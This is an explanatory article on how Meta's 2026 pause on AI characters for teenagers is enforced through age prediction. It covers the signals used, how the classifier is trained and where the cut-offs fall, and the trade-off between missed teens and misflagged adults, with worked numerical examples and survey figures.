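# How Meta's 2026 pause on AI characters for teenagers is enforced on users who say they are adults

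## What Meta paused and whom the pause covers

In January 2026 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it would block teenagers from using its AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona in Meta's apps. Meta called the measure a temporary pause and applied it worldwide. The pause covers users who gave Meta a birthday that makes them 13 to 17, and users who say they are adults but whom Meta's software estimates to be teenagers. Some of these estimates will be wrong, so some teenagers will keep access and some adults will lose it.

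### Characters and the assistant

*Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) explains that users create the characters with Meta's tools and give them different personalities. The main tool is AI Studio. A character might be a running coach, a wizard or a flirtatious stranger. People message the characters on Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, where the exchange looks much like a chat with a friend. Meta also runs a standalone Meta AI app. The company announced the pause "across our apps" without listing them.

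The assistant, Meta AI, is a single general-purpose chatbot in the same family of apps, and it does not play a character. Meta's help page for parents gives sample questions for it, such as asking it to explain photosynthesis or suggest an after-school snack. Teens can still use the assistant, with restrictions. According to the same page, it will not engage with teens on suicide, eating disorders, or romantic or sexual conversations, and will point them to help where appropriate.

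The AI characters and the assistant overlap in use, since both hold open-ended conversations. Another of Meta's sample questions for the assistant comes from a teen who wants to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him. Teens can still confide in the assistant during the pause, but the pause removes the personas, and with them much of what encourages teens to treat a chatbot as a companion.

### From a promise of controls to a pause

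Meta had first planned milder restrictions. On 17 October 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised parents three new controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to turn off all of their teen's one-on-one chats with characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their teen discussed with characters and with the assistant. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not see full conversations or be able to turn off the assistant. Meta planned to start on Instagram in early 2026, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

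The promise followed press reports of sexual conversations between Meta's characters and minors. According to Mosseri and Wang, Meta had already restricted teens to a limited group of characters and to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

Meta had still not released the controls on 23 January 2026. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) was corrected on this point the same day. Meta updated the October post that day to say it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally", starting "in the coming weeks" and lasting until "the updated experience is ready".

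Meta said it paused teens' access because it had started building a new version of the characters, and the promised parental controls would apply to that version. This explains why Meta would not want to build the controls twice, but does not fully explain why teens had to lose access in the meantime. Adults kept the existing characters, and Meta could have left teens with their limited selection until the new version was ready. Perhaps the company no longer wanted teens talking to characters without the promised controls, which were now going to be late.

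Another possible explanation is the timing of legal action against Meta. New Mexico's attorney general was about to take the company to trial over harm to children, and Engadget, citing *Wired*, noted that Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the case. The jury trial opened on 2 February, ten days after the announcement, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Fine Day Radio reported that a trial of Meta, TikTok and YouTube over their apps' harms to children was due in Los Angeles the week after the announcement. The Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general of Texas had also opened investigations. Meta did not connect the pause with any of this. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection, though people at the company had probably noticed it.

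### Where the pause stands in December 2026

Meta has not said exactly when the block took effect, but it was in force by the middle of 2026, when Meta's help page for parents said that teens "can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters". According to the page, Meta has removed the entry points to AI Studio and the option of starting new chats with AIs for users under 18. Teens are therefore stopped before a conversation with a character begins, rather than refused partway through one.

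As of early December 2026, the temporary pause is in its eleventh month, and Meta has announced neither new characters for teens nor a date for them. It has described the planned version only in outline, telling TechCrunch in January that the new characters would talk about subjects like sports and education and would come with parental controls, as Oreskovic reported. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, adds hobbies to the subjects and says that Meta was not abandoning the idea of characters for teens. The characters that teens had in October 2025 already covered education, sports and hobbies, so the parental controls are the main novelty in the plan as described.

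Meta released several parental tools during 2026, and all of those that touch on AI concern the assistant. In April, Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) introduced the first, an Insights tab for parents who supervise a teen's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram, initially in five countries. The tab shows the topics a teen has raised with the assistant over the past seven days, including topics on which the assistant declined to answer, but not the messages themselves. The topics are broad. A parent whose teen asks about that unhappy friend sees the word "Relationships", which also covers questions about couples and about interactions with AI.

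In July Meta began alerting supervising parents on Instagram when a teen discusses suicide or self-harm with the assistant (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*). The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, with other countries to follow (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). On 5 October Meta extended supervision to the standalone Meta AI app, where parents can see topics and choose a stricter "Limited Content" setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes these tools as global. Most recently, on 29 October, Meta said it would alert parents to repeated searches for self-harm content on Facebook and notify them about conversations with Meta AI (Bell, 2026, *Meta will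 now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

In October 2025, Meta promised parents three controls: topic insights for both the assistant and AI characters, a switch to turn characters off, and an option to block individual characters. Parents now have only the topic insights for the assistant. The rest are on hold until the new version, and while the pause works, teenagers have no characters for parents to control.

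The pause began as Meta's own policy, and the court order that followed in New Mexico is narrower. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having "romantic or sexualized" interactions with its chatbots, as KSL NewsRadio reported. The order restricts what a chatbot may discuss with a child, while the pause restricts who may chat with a character at all. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Later that month Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had hoped that nationwide agreement would include the same ban and was disappointed that it did not, according to his comments in Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

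### The wording on the two groups

In its January update, Meta said the pause applies to "anyone who has given us a teen birthday" and to "people who claim to be adults but who we suspect are teens". Meta bases the suspicion on what it calls "our age prediction technology".

Only the birthday on the account determines whether a user belongs to the first group. Suppose a 14-year-old entered 1998 as her birth year when she opened her Instagram account. Meta's records would now list her as in her late twenties. If the pause relied on birthdays alone, she would keep access to AI characters, while a classmate who entered her real date of birth would lose it. The classmate would then have a reason to open a second account with an earlier birth year.

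Before the pause, Meta offered users it treated as teens a limited selection of characters, without romance. Anyone who passed for an adult could talk to the rest, so a teen who gave a false birthday may have had access to more characters than one who gave her real age. A pause based only on stated age would have taken the tamer characters from honest teens and left the others open to teens who had lied.

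In October 2025, before the pause, Mosseri and Wang conceded that teens might try to get around the protections of Teen Accounts, the restricted account type that Meta applies to users it believes are teens. They said that Meta was already using AI to place suspected teens under those protections "even if they tell us they're adults". In January, Meta could therefore add one more restriction to those it already imposed on suspected teens, without needing a new way to find those who had lied about their age.

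Taken literally, though, the second half of Meta's sentence covers anyone the software suspects is a teenager, whatever their real age. The pause therefore applies to a 30-year-old whom the software takes for 16, but not to a teenager who gave Meta an adult birthday and whom the software takes for an adult. Meta did not say in the announcement how strong the suspicion has to be, how many accounts it affects, or how an adult wrongly suspected of being a teenager gets the characters back.

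The parental tools also depend on how Meta sorts accounts by age. Parents supervise Teen Accounts, so a teen whom Meta takes for an adult avoids the topic insights and alerts as well as the pause. Even when Meta identifies a teen correctly, the tools work only if a parent has set up supervision. Meta reported in April that the number of supervised American teens had more than doubled since the previous year, but it did not say how many there were.

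### Four ways to establish an age

Age assurance is any method of finding out how old a user is or which age group they belong to. The methods differ widely in what they ask of the user and in how much they can establish about the user's age.

**Stated age** is the age calculated from the birthday a user enters, with no further check. It requires no effort from anyone, and it is only as reliable as the user is honest.

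**Age inference** means estimating a person's age from indirect evidence. A cashier can make a fairly good guess, without asking or seeing a document, if a customer always comes in at half past three on weekdays with a school bag and complains about a maths test. Meta's age prediction is software that estimates a user's age in a similar way, from an account's activity and contents.

**Facial age estimation** software estimates a person's age from a selfie or short video without identifying them. It can make the same kinds of mistakes as a cashier who judges age by appearance, such as taking a tall 16-year-old for an adult or a young-looking 25-year-old for a teenager.

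**Age verification** establishes a user's date of birth from a source other than the user's word. Online, the user uploads an identity document, such as a driving licence, or a company checks the user's details against an official record. A company can't get a date of birth from the user's habits or face.

Verification is the most accurate method, but a company cannot ask only minors for documents, because it does not yet know who they are. In Gioino's words, "verifying a child's age tends to mean verifying everyone's". Inference spares most adults that request. It uses data the company already holds, can cover every account, and can run without users doing anything or knowing about it. However, it gives the company a probability rather than a date of birth. A company can also combine the methods by inferring ages across all accounts first, then asking for a selfie or a document only where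 the inference casts doubt on the stated age.

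## How Meta decides that a self-declared adult is probably a teenager

Meta's age prediction software compares an account's activity with typical activity on teenagers' and adults' accounts. If an account with an adult birthday resembles a teenager's closely enough, Meta treats its holder as a teen. Meta has described most of these steps in scattered posts since 2021, but it has not published the full list of signals or how much each one counts.

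### What the software looks at

A signal is any piece of evidence about a person's age. The plainest example is a birthday message, which Diwanji (2021) described in *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* "Happy 21st Bday!" states the recipient's age, and a message about a quinceañera, the celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday, implies it. Diwanji, then the company's vice president of youth products, also said that when a user links a Facebook account to an Instagram account, the company applies the age given on one to the other. That could expose a teen who told the truth on Facebook and lied on Instagram, but not one who gave the same false birthday on both.

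A year later, Meta (2022) published an engineering post about what it then called its adult classifier, a model that sorted users into adults (18 and over) and teens (13 to 17). Its signals included when a person created their account and how they interacted with other profiles and content, because people of the same age tend to respond similarly to some kinds of content. Meta was also testing models to tell teens from adults by their writing style.

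In an Associated Press explainer, Ortutay (2026) lists more everyday signals, such as what people like, what they linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. Most of these are weak evidence on their own. For example, an account that is inactive during school hours might belong to a pupil or a teacher.

Several weak signals together can be fairly convincing. The 14-year-old who entered 1998 as her birth year has a two-year-old account, mostly follows pupils at one school, is offline during lessons, and watches what other 14-year-olds watch. A 28-year-old could match any one of these signals, but few would match all four.

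Meta's AI also analyses posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades, according to the company's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), published on 5 May. Meta said it was extending this analysis to more places, including Instagram Live and Facebook Groups. However, it described the analysis as a way of finding children under 13, whom it bans from Instagram and Facebook, and did not list the clues it uses to find 13- to 17-year-olds with adult birthdays on their accounts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, treats the searches for the two age groups as separate technologies.

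There is some reason to think Meta also uses the text clues to estimate age for the pause. Australian law bars under-16s from social media, and Meta (2026), reporting on its compliance with that ban, said it uses the same kind of analysis to find them. Meta therefore already uses the method to look for 13- to 15-year-olds in at least one country. It would also have little reason to ignore "Year 9" in the bio of a user who claims to be 28. Still, Meta has not confirmed that its age estimate for the pause uses this text analysis.

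### Training a model when birthdays are unreliable

Engineers build a classifier by giving it many examples with the right answers, known as labels, and adjusting it until its output mostly matches them. The obvious label for an account is the user's stated age, but Meta has reason to doubt it. If Meta used stated ages alone, the 14-year-old would be labelled an adult in the training data, and her account would make the model more likely to classify similar accounts as adult.

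A few such mistakes do little harm. If most users are honest, the girl's account will still look more like those of honest teens than those of honest adults, and the model can classify her correctly even though her label is wrong. False birthdays become a problem when they are common, and Meta's minimum age gives children a reason to lie early. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to join will turn 18 in Meta's records at age 15, without having to lie again. If enough children do this, the training data will label the behavior of many 15-year-olds as that of 18-year-olds.

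Meta's 2022 post describes a check on this problem. Meta removes identifying details from data it considers strong evidence of age, such as birthday posts, and reviewers label each example as coming from an adult or a teen. Every time Meta retrains the model, it compares the model's answers with the labels in this "evaluation dataset". Meta did not say where the training labels come from. Diwanji's account suggests a mixture of birthday messages and stated ages, so Meta probably trains the model on plentiful but unreliable labels and tests it on a smaller, cleaner set.

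The cleaner set also has a weakness, because it contains people whose accounts include birthday posts or something equally revealing, and those people are likely to be easier to classify. A teen with a second account, under a made-up name that only a few friends know about, may never get a birthday message on it. Meta said it had a framework for keeping the evaluation set representative of its users, but did not explain how the framework handles accounts like this.

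Language also limits the classifier. Meta tests it country by country before using it, and said in 2022 that it needed reviewers fluent in each language and that collecting enough labels could take years. The company has since extended its search for suspected teens worldwide, but has not said which languages it now has enough labels for.

Documents and official records would give Meta better labels, but it can't store every age it checks. According to ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology, the 2026 settlement lets Meta keep covered age-assurance data only long enough to determine a user's age status, with exceptions that include certain data about under-13s. The attorneys general also released Meta from specified claims under children's privacy law over data it needs to detect under-13s, and Meta's commitment to build a detection model depends on this release. Such a model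 is hard to train without collecting data from the children it is meant to detect.

### From an estimate to a restricted account

The adult classifier labels each account as an adult's or a teen's. A classifier of this type usually estimates the probability that the user is a teen, and the company picks a cut-off above which it treats the account as a teen's. Suppose the model gives our 14-year-old an 85% chance of being a teen. She would lose the AI characters if the cut-off were 80%, but keep them if it were 90%. Meta has not published the cut-off it uses for the pause.

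When Meta suspects that an account belongs to a teen, it changes the settings without waiting for the user to agree. Meta's *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025) shows the notice that users see, which asks them to review their updated safety settings. The new settings restrict who can contact them and what they see, and stop them from broadcasting live. Meta said that it might make mistakes and would let people change the settings back. Biometric Update, a trade publication, pointed to a selfie check by the company Yoti as a way for adults to do so.

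If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and will delete it unless the user proves their age. This is harsher than its response to suspected teenagers, which makes sense because a 15-year-old is allowed an account with restrictions, while a child under 13 isn't allowed one at all.

eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* noted that Meta had not explained whether a person reviews flagged accounts before it restricts them. For the 13-to-17 search this seems unlikely as a general rule, because by May 2026 Meta had moved millions of accounts.

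The estimate can also change. Meta said in 2022 that it regularly reruns the classifier with recent information, so an account classified as an adult's in March may be classified as a teenager's in June, after more activity. Anyone who first gave an under-18 birthday and tries to change it to an adult one must confirm the change with an identity document or Yoti's facial age estimation.

### From a test in one country to a worldwide search

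Meta was using inferred age long before the pause. In 2021 it used inferred age to stop adults on Instagram from messaging young people who did not follow them, and the 2022 post gave Facebook Dating as an example of an adult feature that correct classification helps keep teens out of. In April 2025 Meta began a broader effort, which it called "a big change", to find teens' accounts that listed an adult birthday and move them into Teen Account settings.

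| Date | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | United States (test) | |
| September 2025 | United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | |
| May 2026 | 27 EU countries, Brazil | United States |
| June 2026 | | United Kingdom, EU (as planned in May) |
| November 2026 | Worldwide | Expansion continuing |

Signs of the wider expansion appeared before November. In June, Meta's (2026) announcement of new teen protections for India included AI-powered age detection. In August, after the 2026 settlement, Meta promised to strengthen its technology for identifying 13- to 17-year-olds who give an adult birthday.

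Meta announced the worldwide step on 9 November 2026, in a newsroom post on expanding Teen Account protections. *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* (Hussain, 2026) reported that Meta was extending the search on Instagram to all countries, continuing its rollout on Facebook, and would launch similar technology on Threads, its text-based social network, later in 2026. *Meta Is Expanding AI Age Detection For Instagram Teen Accounts* (Holt, 2026) also reported more use on Facebook and Threads. Meta expected to bring millions more teens under the restrictions, according to *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (EconoTimes, 2026). Meta also began showing parents in the United States a notification and a video about how it estimates age and how they can help confirm their teen's age.

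Meta announced the pause as a worldwide measure in January, but by then it had announced its search for teens with adult birthdays only on Instagram and only in four countries. It added Brazil in May and most of the rest of the world in November.

Meta may have used its older classifier to withhold AI characters elsewhere without moving the accounts into Teen Account settings. The Facebook Dating example suggests that it could have, but Meta has not said that it did. If it did not, a teen in most countries could have kept the characters for much of 2026 just by having given a false birthday.

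### Photos, videos and facial recognition

In May 2026 Meta added what it calls visual analysis, starting in selected countries. Its AI scans photos and videos for clues about age, which helps most on accounts with little text. *How Meta wants to profile 13-year-olds on Insta, Facebook* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW, gives the example of a birthday cake with too few candles for an adult.

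Visual analysis, as Meta describes it, estimates whether somebody in a picture looks underage without establishing who that person is. Meta says this is not facial recognition, which turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with embeddings of other faces to identify the person or check whether two pictures show the same person.

Meta's distinction between visual analysis and facial recognition holds on the question of identification. A stranger with a photo of an unknown girl could use facial recognition to get her name, but with access to Meta's visual analysis would learn only that she looks about 12.

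It is unclear whether the software uses biometric data, partly because the term has more than one meaning. Meta's original text in May gave height and bone structure as examples of visual cues, as Biometric Update reported in an article critical of the method. Meta later removed those words, and on 31 July it added a correction stating that the AI uses no biometric data and creates no "facial fingerprints". Meta presented the correction as a clarification and did not announce any change to the software. Guessing age from the shape of a face uses biometric data if the term covers any measurement of the body, but may not if it covers only measurements that can identify someone.

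Meta has had trouble with this distinction before. It once withdrew some photo filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois, which have strict biometric privacy laws, though it said they did not use facial recognition. Biometric Update reported that Meta did not want to fight the two states in court over this. Meta also has an AI image feature that does compare a user's photos by embedding. Under its terms, users waive claims under both states' laws, and Meta promises to delete the embeddings within seconds. Meta's lawyers evidently see a real difference between estimating and matching, but the filter withdrawal suggests that saying a feature does not use facial recognition may not be enough to avoid a lawsuit.

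The distinction misses part of the objection. DW reported criticism that the analysis is invasive and relies on extensive age profiles. Meta can build such a profile without recognising a face, because the photo is already on an account, usually with a name attached. Users who dislike Meta examining family photos for signs of childhood will not be much reassured that the software doesn't identify the people in them.

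Avoiding recognition also makes the estimate less reliable. People post pictures of their friends, children and little brothers, and the natural way to pick out the account holder is to look for the face that appears most often, which requires comparing faces. According to Meta's July description, the AI looks for patterns suggesting that someone in the photo is underage, but that person may not be the account holder. The system has to rely on captions and the rest of the profile to tell.

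It is not clear that photos affect the pause. Meta introduced visual analysis to find users under 13. WSOC-TV's *Meta expands use of AI to identify teens* (2026), a short item from a Charlotte station, describes Meta analysing pictures to identify teens who claim to be adults. Meta may have widened its use of visual analysis since May, or the station may have conflated the search for under-13s with the search for these teens. Meta's own May text, which treats the two searches separately, is the better evidence for now.

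### Which AI characters the inference reaches

The link between Meta's age inference and the pause is well documented on Instagram, because Meta openly searches the app for teenagers whose accounts list an adult birthday. Since November, Meta's announced policy has been to run this search worldwide, though it may take some time to reach every account.

Meta's announcements about finding suspected teenagers on Facebook cover only the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU so far, and it is expanding further. Messenger also has Teen Accounts, but Meta has not announced a separate search for teenagers there. Many people use Messenger through a Facebook account, so if Meta suspects on Facebook that a user is a teenager, it could treat them as one on Messenger too.

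WhatsApp also has AI characters, but Meta has not described any signals for identifying teens there or said what happens to a suspected teen. Its May 2026 post on age prediction names only Instagram and Facebook as places where Meta looks for suspected teens, and the November expansion adds only Threads.

The classifier would also have less information on WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that Meta can't read them, and a typical account has no long history of public posts and comments. The classifier might still have contacts, group memberships, hours of use and a profile photo. Meta could get more information from the same person's Instagram or Facebook account if it connects the two, but that depends more on the design of the ban than on the classifier.

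### Four difficult accounts

An account opened an hour ago with an adult birthday has no birthday messages, few friends and almost no activity for the classifier to assess. Meta recognised this problem in 2022, when it said that it separately checks how well the classifier performs for people new to the platform, but it did not publish the results. A new user presumably counts as an adult until evidence builds up. Meta hasn't said how long that takes, and the user can start a conversation with an AI character on the first day.

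Two other measures help a little. Meta restricts people who keep trying different birthdays at sign-up, and it has strengthened its systems for stopping people whose accounts it removed from opening new ones. But a teen whom Meta has moved into a Teen Account still has that account, so opening a second one may not count as re-registering.

In Australia, Meta now has evidence of a user's age that does not depend on the user's activity. When parents set up a teen's iPhone, they can have the app store confirm the teen's age and assign an age range. Apple passes that range to the developer whenever the teen downloads an app, so Meta can have it before the teen posts anything. Meta announced this on 9 November 2026 and complained that the signal was inconsistent, because app stores and developers can choose whether to use it. The signal also depends on a parent having set up the phone correctly.

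The second account belongs to a 17-year-old whose friends are 19. She left school early, works in a café and spends her evenings with colleagues. Her friends, her hours and what she watches all suggest that she is an adult, and the only evidence against that may be a birthday message with her age in it. Her case would be hard even with perfect data, because the model has to separate users at exactly 18 and people's behavior changes gradually around that age. The model will probably classify her as an adult.

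Friends' stated ages can also mislead the software about younger teens. If a whole class of 14-year-olds joined with false birthdays, each of them will have classmates listed as adults among their friends. Meta could reduce the error by using its own estimates of the friends' ages instead, but it has not said which it uses. Ortutay describes a related check in which Meta looks at the friends of children whose accounts it removes for being under 13. Young people tend to know other young people, so this check can work even if all of them lied about their ages.

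An adult who coaches a youth team presents the opposite problem. He follows his players, comments on their posts, and publishes photos of 14-year-olds with captions about the under-15 league. eWeek used a coach as an example of how the person in a picture may not be the account's owner. Text analysis could mistake him for a teenager just as visual analysis could, because his captions constantly mention young ages and school years.

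The age of his account may keep an adult youth football coach from being classified as a teenager. If he opened it in 2010, he would be about 24 now even if he was only eight at the time. Unless the account has changed hands, he can't be 15, however much of his activity concerns youth football. A 22-year-old assistant coach who has just opened an account for the team has no such protection. Most of that account's activity concerns teenagers, so Meta would need to give weight to signals such as adult colleagues or his own birthday messages to classify him correctly.

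In the last case, a 13-year-old uses her mother's account. The mother gave her real birthday, has had the account for 15 years and got dozens of messages when she turned 42. Meta correctly estimates that the account belongs to an adult, but the daughter is talking to the AI character.

If a daughter uses her mother's account, changes in activity, such as a burst of use after school and a sudden interest in videos popular with her classmates, might reveal her. But if she uses it for 20 minutes a day, her mother's activity will obscure hers. What she tells the AI character could reveal far more, particularly if she complains about her teachers, but Meta's May list of places it searches for age clues does not include chats with AI. An identity check would not help because the mother would pass it. Apple's age range might help if the daughter logs in on her own phone and Meta compares the range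 with the birthday on the account, but not if she uses her mother's phone.

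## The two errors and how they are counted

Meta's age prediction can make two errors. A missed teen is a teenager whom it classifies as an adult and who therefore keeps access to the AI characters. The 17-year-old who works in a café would probably be one. A misflagged adult is an adult whom it classifies as a teenager and who loses access, as could happen to the 22-year-old assistant coach with a new account.

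Three fractions describe how often this happens:

- Miss rate = missed teens ÷ all teens
- Misflag rate = misflagged adults ÷ all adults
- Share of flags that are right = teens caught ÷ (teens caught + misflagged adults)

A flag is a decision to treat an account with an adult birthday as a teen's. The software only has to find teens who claim to be adults, so "all teens" here means all teens whose accounts list an adult birthday, and "all adults" means all adults whose accounts list one.

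A parent would care most about the miss rate, and an adult user about the misflag rate. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to teens. All three fractions count accounts, so a 13-year-old who borrows her mother's account isn't counted as an error in any of them.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Most sources use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meaning of each depends on what the test is meant to detect. A false positive is a minor who gets through if the test is meant to detect adults and let them in, but an adult restricted by mistake if it is meant to detect teens and restrict them.

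The 2026 settlement takes the first approach. Its false positives are minors identified as over 18, as Ortutay explains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, accordingly calls an adult wrongly identified as under 18 a false negative. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) test facial age estimation software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, they also call a minor who passes an age check a false positive.

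However, the same NIST programme has a "child online safety" test, in which the software must identify people aged 13 to 16. Biometric Update reported that test's false positive rates for under-13s and for people aged 17 and over, meaning how often the software wrongly placed them in the 13-to-16 group. A 30-year-old whom the software takes for 15 is therefore a false positive in this test but a false negative in another NIST test. When a company advertises a low false positive rate, it could mean either that its software rarely mistakes teens for adults or that it rarely mistakes adults for teens.

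### What moving the cut-off does

If Meta set its cut-off at a 90% probability of being a teen, it would flag only accounts that look very much like a teenager's. Lowering the cut-off to 60% would catch more teens, but it would also flag adults who score between 60% and 90%, such as some youth coaches and 18-year-olds who are still at school. As long as the model stays the same, Meta can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

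The NIST tests put numbers on this trade-off for facial age estimation. Shops and websites that use such software often set a "challenge age" above the legal limit and ask anyone who looks younger than that for further proof. Raising the challenge age has the same effect as lowering Meta's cut-off, because more people fall on the restricted side. Hanaoka and colleagues published these results for an algorithm that Yoti, the company behind Meta's selfie check, submitted in July 2025:

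| Challenge age | Minors who pass | Adults who must give further proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The figures for minors give 17-year-olds the most weight, on the assumption that they are the most likely to try to get past a check. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. Much of the burden on adults comes from the challenge age. If it is set at 25, seven of the 54 adult ages fall below it, so 13% of these adults would need further proof even if every age estimate were perfect.

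These percentages don't measure Meta's age prediction, which mostly works from account activity. But any system that turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or no has the same trade-off.

Reducing both errors at once takes better evidence or a model that makes better use of the same evidence. On the same set of photos and at the same challenge age of 25, an algorithm from Incode passed 1.1% of minors and challenged 10.0% of adults, while one from Neurotechnology passed 7.5% and challenged 14.0%. Changing the challenge age could not have lowered both error rates for Neurotechnology's algorithm.

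More evidence about the same person can help in the same way. *A-GE* (2026), a paper on estimating age from a person's movements, tried averaging the probabilities from two separate observations of someone before applying the cut-off, so that an odd result in one would count for less. On Instagram, the extra evidence might be a single birthday message.

### A worked example with a million accounts

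These numbers are illustrative, not Meta's. Suppose 1,000,000 accounts have adult birthdays and 2% of them, or 20,000, belong to teens. At a miss rate of 10%, Meta would catch 18,000 of these teen accounts and miss 2,000.

Because there are 49 times as many adults as teens, even a low misflag rate would affect many adults. With a misflag rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, Meta would flag 9,800 of the 980,000 adults, and about 65% of the 27,800 flagged accounts would belong to teens. If the misflag rate were 3%, Meta would flag 29,400 adults, and only about 38% of its flags would be right, so most of the people who lost the AI characters would be adults.

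The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. If p is the share of these accounts that belong to teens, m the miss rate and f the misflag rate, then

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) ÷ (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

With the miss rate still at 10%, the formula gives:

| Accounts that belong to teens | Flags that are right at a 1% misflag rate | Flags that are right at a 3% misflag rate |
|---|---|---|
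| 0.5% | 31% | 13% |
| 1% | 48% | 23% |
| 2% | 65% | 38% |
| 5% | 83% | 61% |

Within each column, the software is equally good at telling teens from adults in every row. A larger share of its flags are wrong in rows where fewer teens list adult birthdays, because there are fewer teens to find.

A successful search also makes later searches harder. After Meta moves the 27,800 flagged accounts in the example, teens hold 2,000 of the remaining 972,200 accounts, or about 0.2%. A second search with fresh evidence and the same error rates would flag far more adults than teens, unless new teens join with false birthdays.

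A single accuracy figure, usually the share of all decisions that are correct, hides all of this. With a misflag rate of 1%, Meta is right about 988,200 of the million accounts, or 98.8%. Software that never flagged anyone would still score 98%, because it would be right about all 980,000 adults while missing every teen. With a misflag rate of 3%, Meta's accuracy falls to 96.9%, which is lower than if it flagged no one, even though its software catches 18,000 of the 20,000 teens.

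Accuracy also depends on the mix of teens and adults in the test. The same software, with a 10% miss rate and a 1% misflag rate, would be 94.5% accurate instead of 98.8% if the company tested it on equal numbers of teens and adults. Readers can learn very little from an accuracy figure published without the two error rates, or at least the mix.

### How many teens give an adult birthday

The best public evidence for checking the assumed 2% is a survey that YouGov ran in August 2024 for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024) reports that 27% of 13- to 17-year-olds with their own social media profile had at least one profile with an age of 18 or over.

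The shares on Meta's apps were somewhat lower. Among teens with an Instagram profile, 19% of those aged 13 to 15 and 17% of those aged 16 or 17 had an adult age on it. On Facebook, the shares were 17% and 24%. Each figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 teens, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Ofcom describes its results as minimum estimates, and there are reasons to think the true shares were higher. The children were reporting their own rule-breaking through a parent's YouGov account, according to Ofcom's *Children’s Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*. A fifth of the respondents in the August 2024 survey did not know what age they had entered at sign-up. If they had joined before they were 13, the researchers assumed they had entered 13, though some had probably entered an older age.

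Many of these teens may have joined as children by claiming to be 13, without ever claiming to be adults. The survey counts their profiles the same way as that of a 15-year-old who deliberately entered an adult birthday.

People also cite an older figure of one third, from Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022), which reported on a pilot survey of 8- to 17-year-olds. The corresponding figure in August 2024 was 22%, but the drop doesn't show that lying became less common, because Ofcom changed the calculation in between to allow for children who had since corrected their dates of birth.

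The series has ended. The official notice for Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* lists the release as cancelled because the method is no longer feasible. The last survey took place in early 2025, before Meta extended its search for teens whose accounts list adult birthdays to the UK that September, so the series can't show whether the search reduced the number of such teens.

The survey measures the share of teens who have an adult birthday on their profile. The worked example depends on the share of accounts with adult birthdays that belong to teens, which is far smaller because adults hold most of those accounts. Instagram has said that 8% of its users are aged 13 to 16, as Biometric Update reported, which allows a rough conversion, assuming this figure reflects stated ages and the other 92% have adult birthdays. If one teen in five has an adult birthday, the 8 honest teens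 in every 100 users are four-fifths of the real total of 10. The other two make up about 2.2% of the 92 users with adult birthdays.

This supports 2% as a reasonable assumption, but not as a measurement, because the 8% leaves out 17-year-olds and may not describe the same country or year as the survey. Second accounts complicate the count further, since a teen whose main account shows their real age can keep using the AI characters through a second one with an adult birthday. In the 2024 survey, 23% of the 16- and 17-year-olds with an Instagram profile had more than one.

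### Errors near the eighteenth birthday

Most errors involve people close to the age limit. An estimate that is two years too high still puts a 13-year-old at only 15, but it puts a 17-year-old at 19. In the NIST tests, even one of the best algorithms, from Regula Forensics, estimated that 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds were 25 or older.

The probabilities in *A-GE* follow the same pattern. The estimate was on average about 0.05 from the cut-off for wrong decisions and 0.14 to 0.23 for correct ones, depending on the age limit, so the software's errors were mostly in uncertain cases.

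As a result, the error rate among young adults can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose that 49,000 of the 980,000 adults in the worked example are 18 or 19. The 9,800 misflagged adults could include 7,350 from this group (15% of it) and 2,450 of the 931,000 older adults (about 0.3%). The overall misflag rate would still be 1%, but a 19-year-old would be more than fifty times as likely as a 40-year-old to lose access to the AI characters by mistake.

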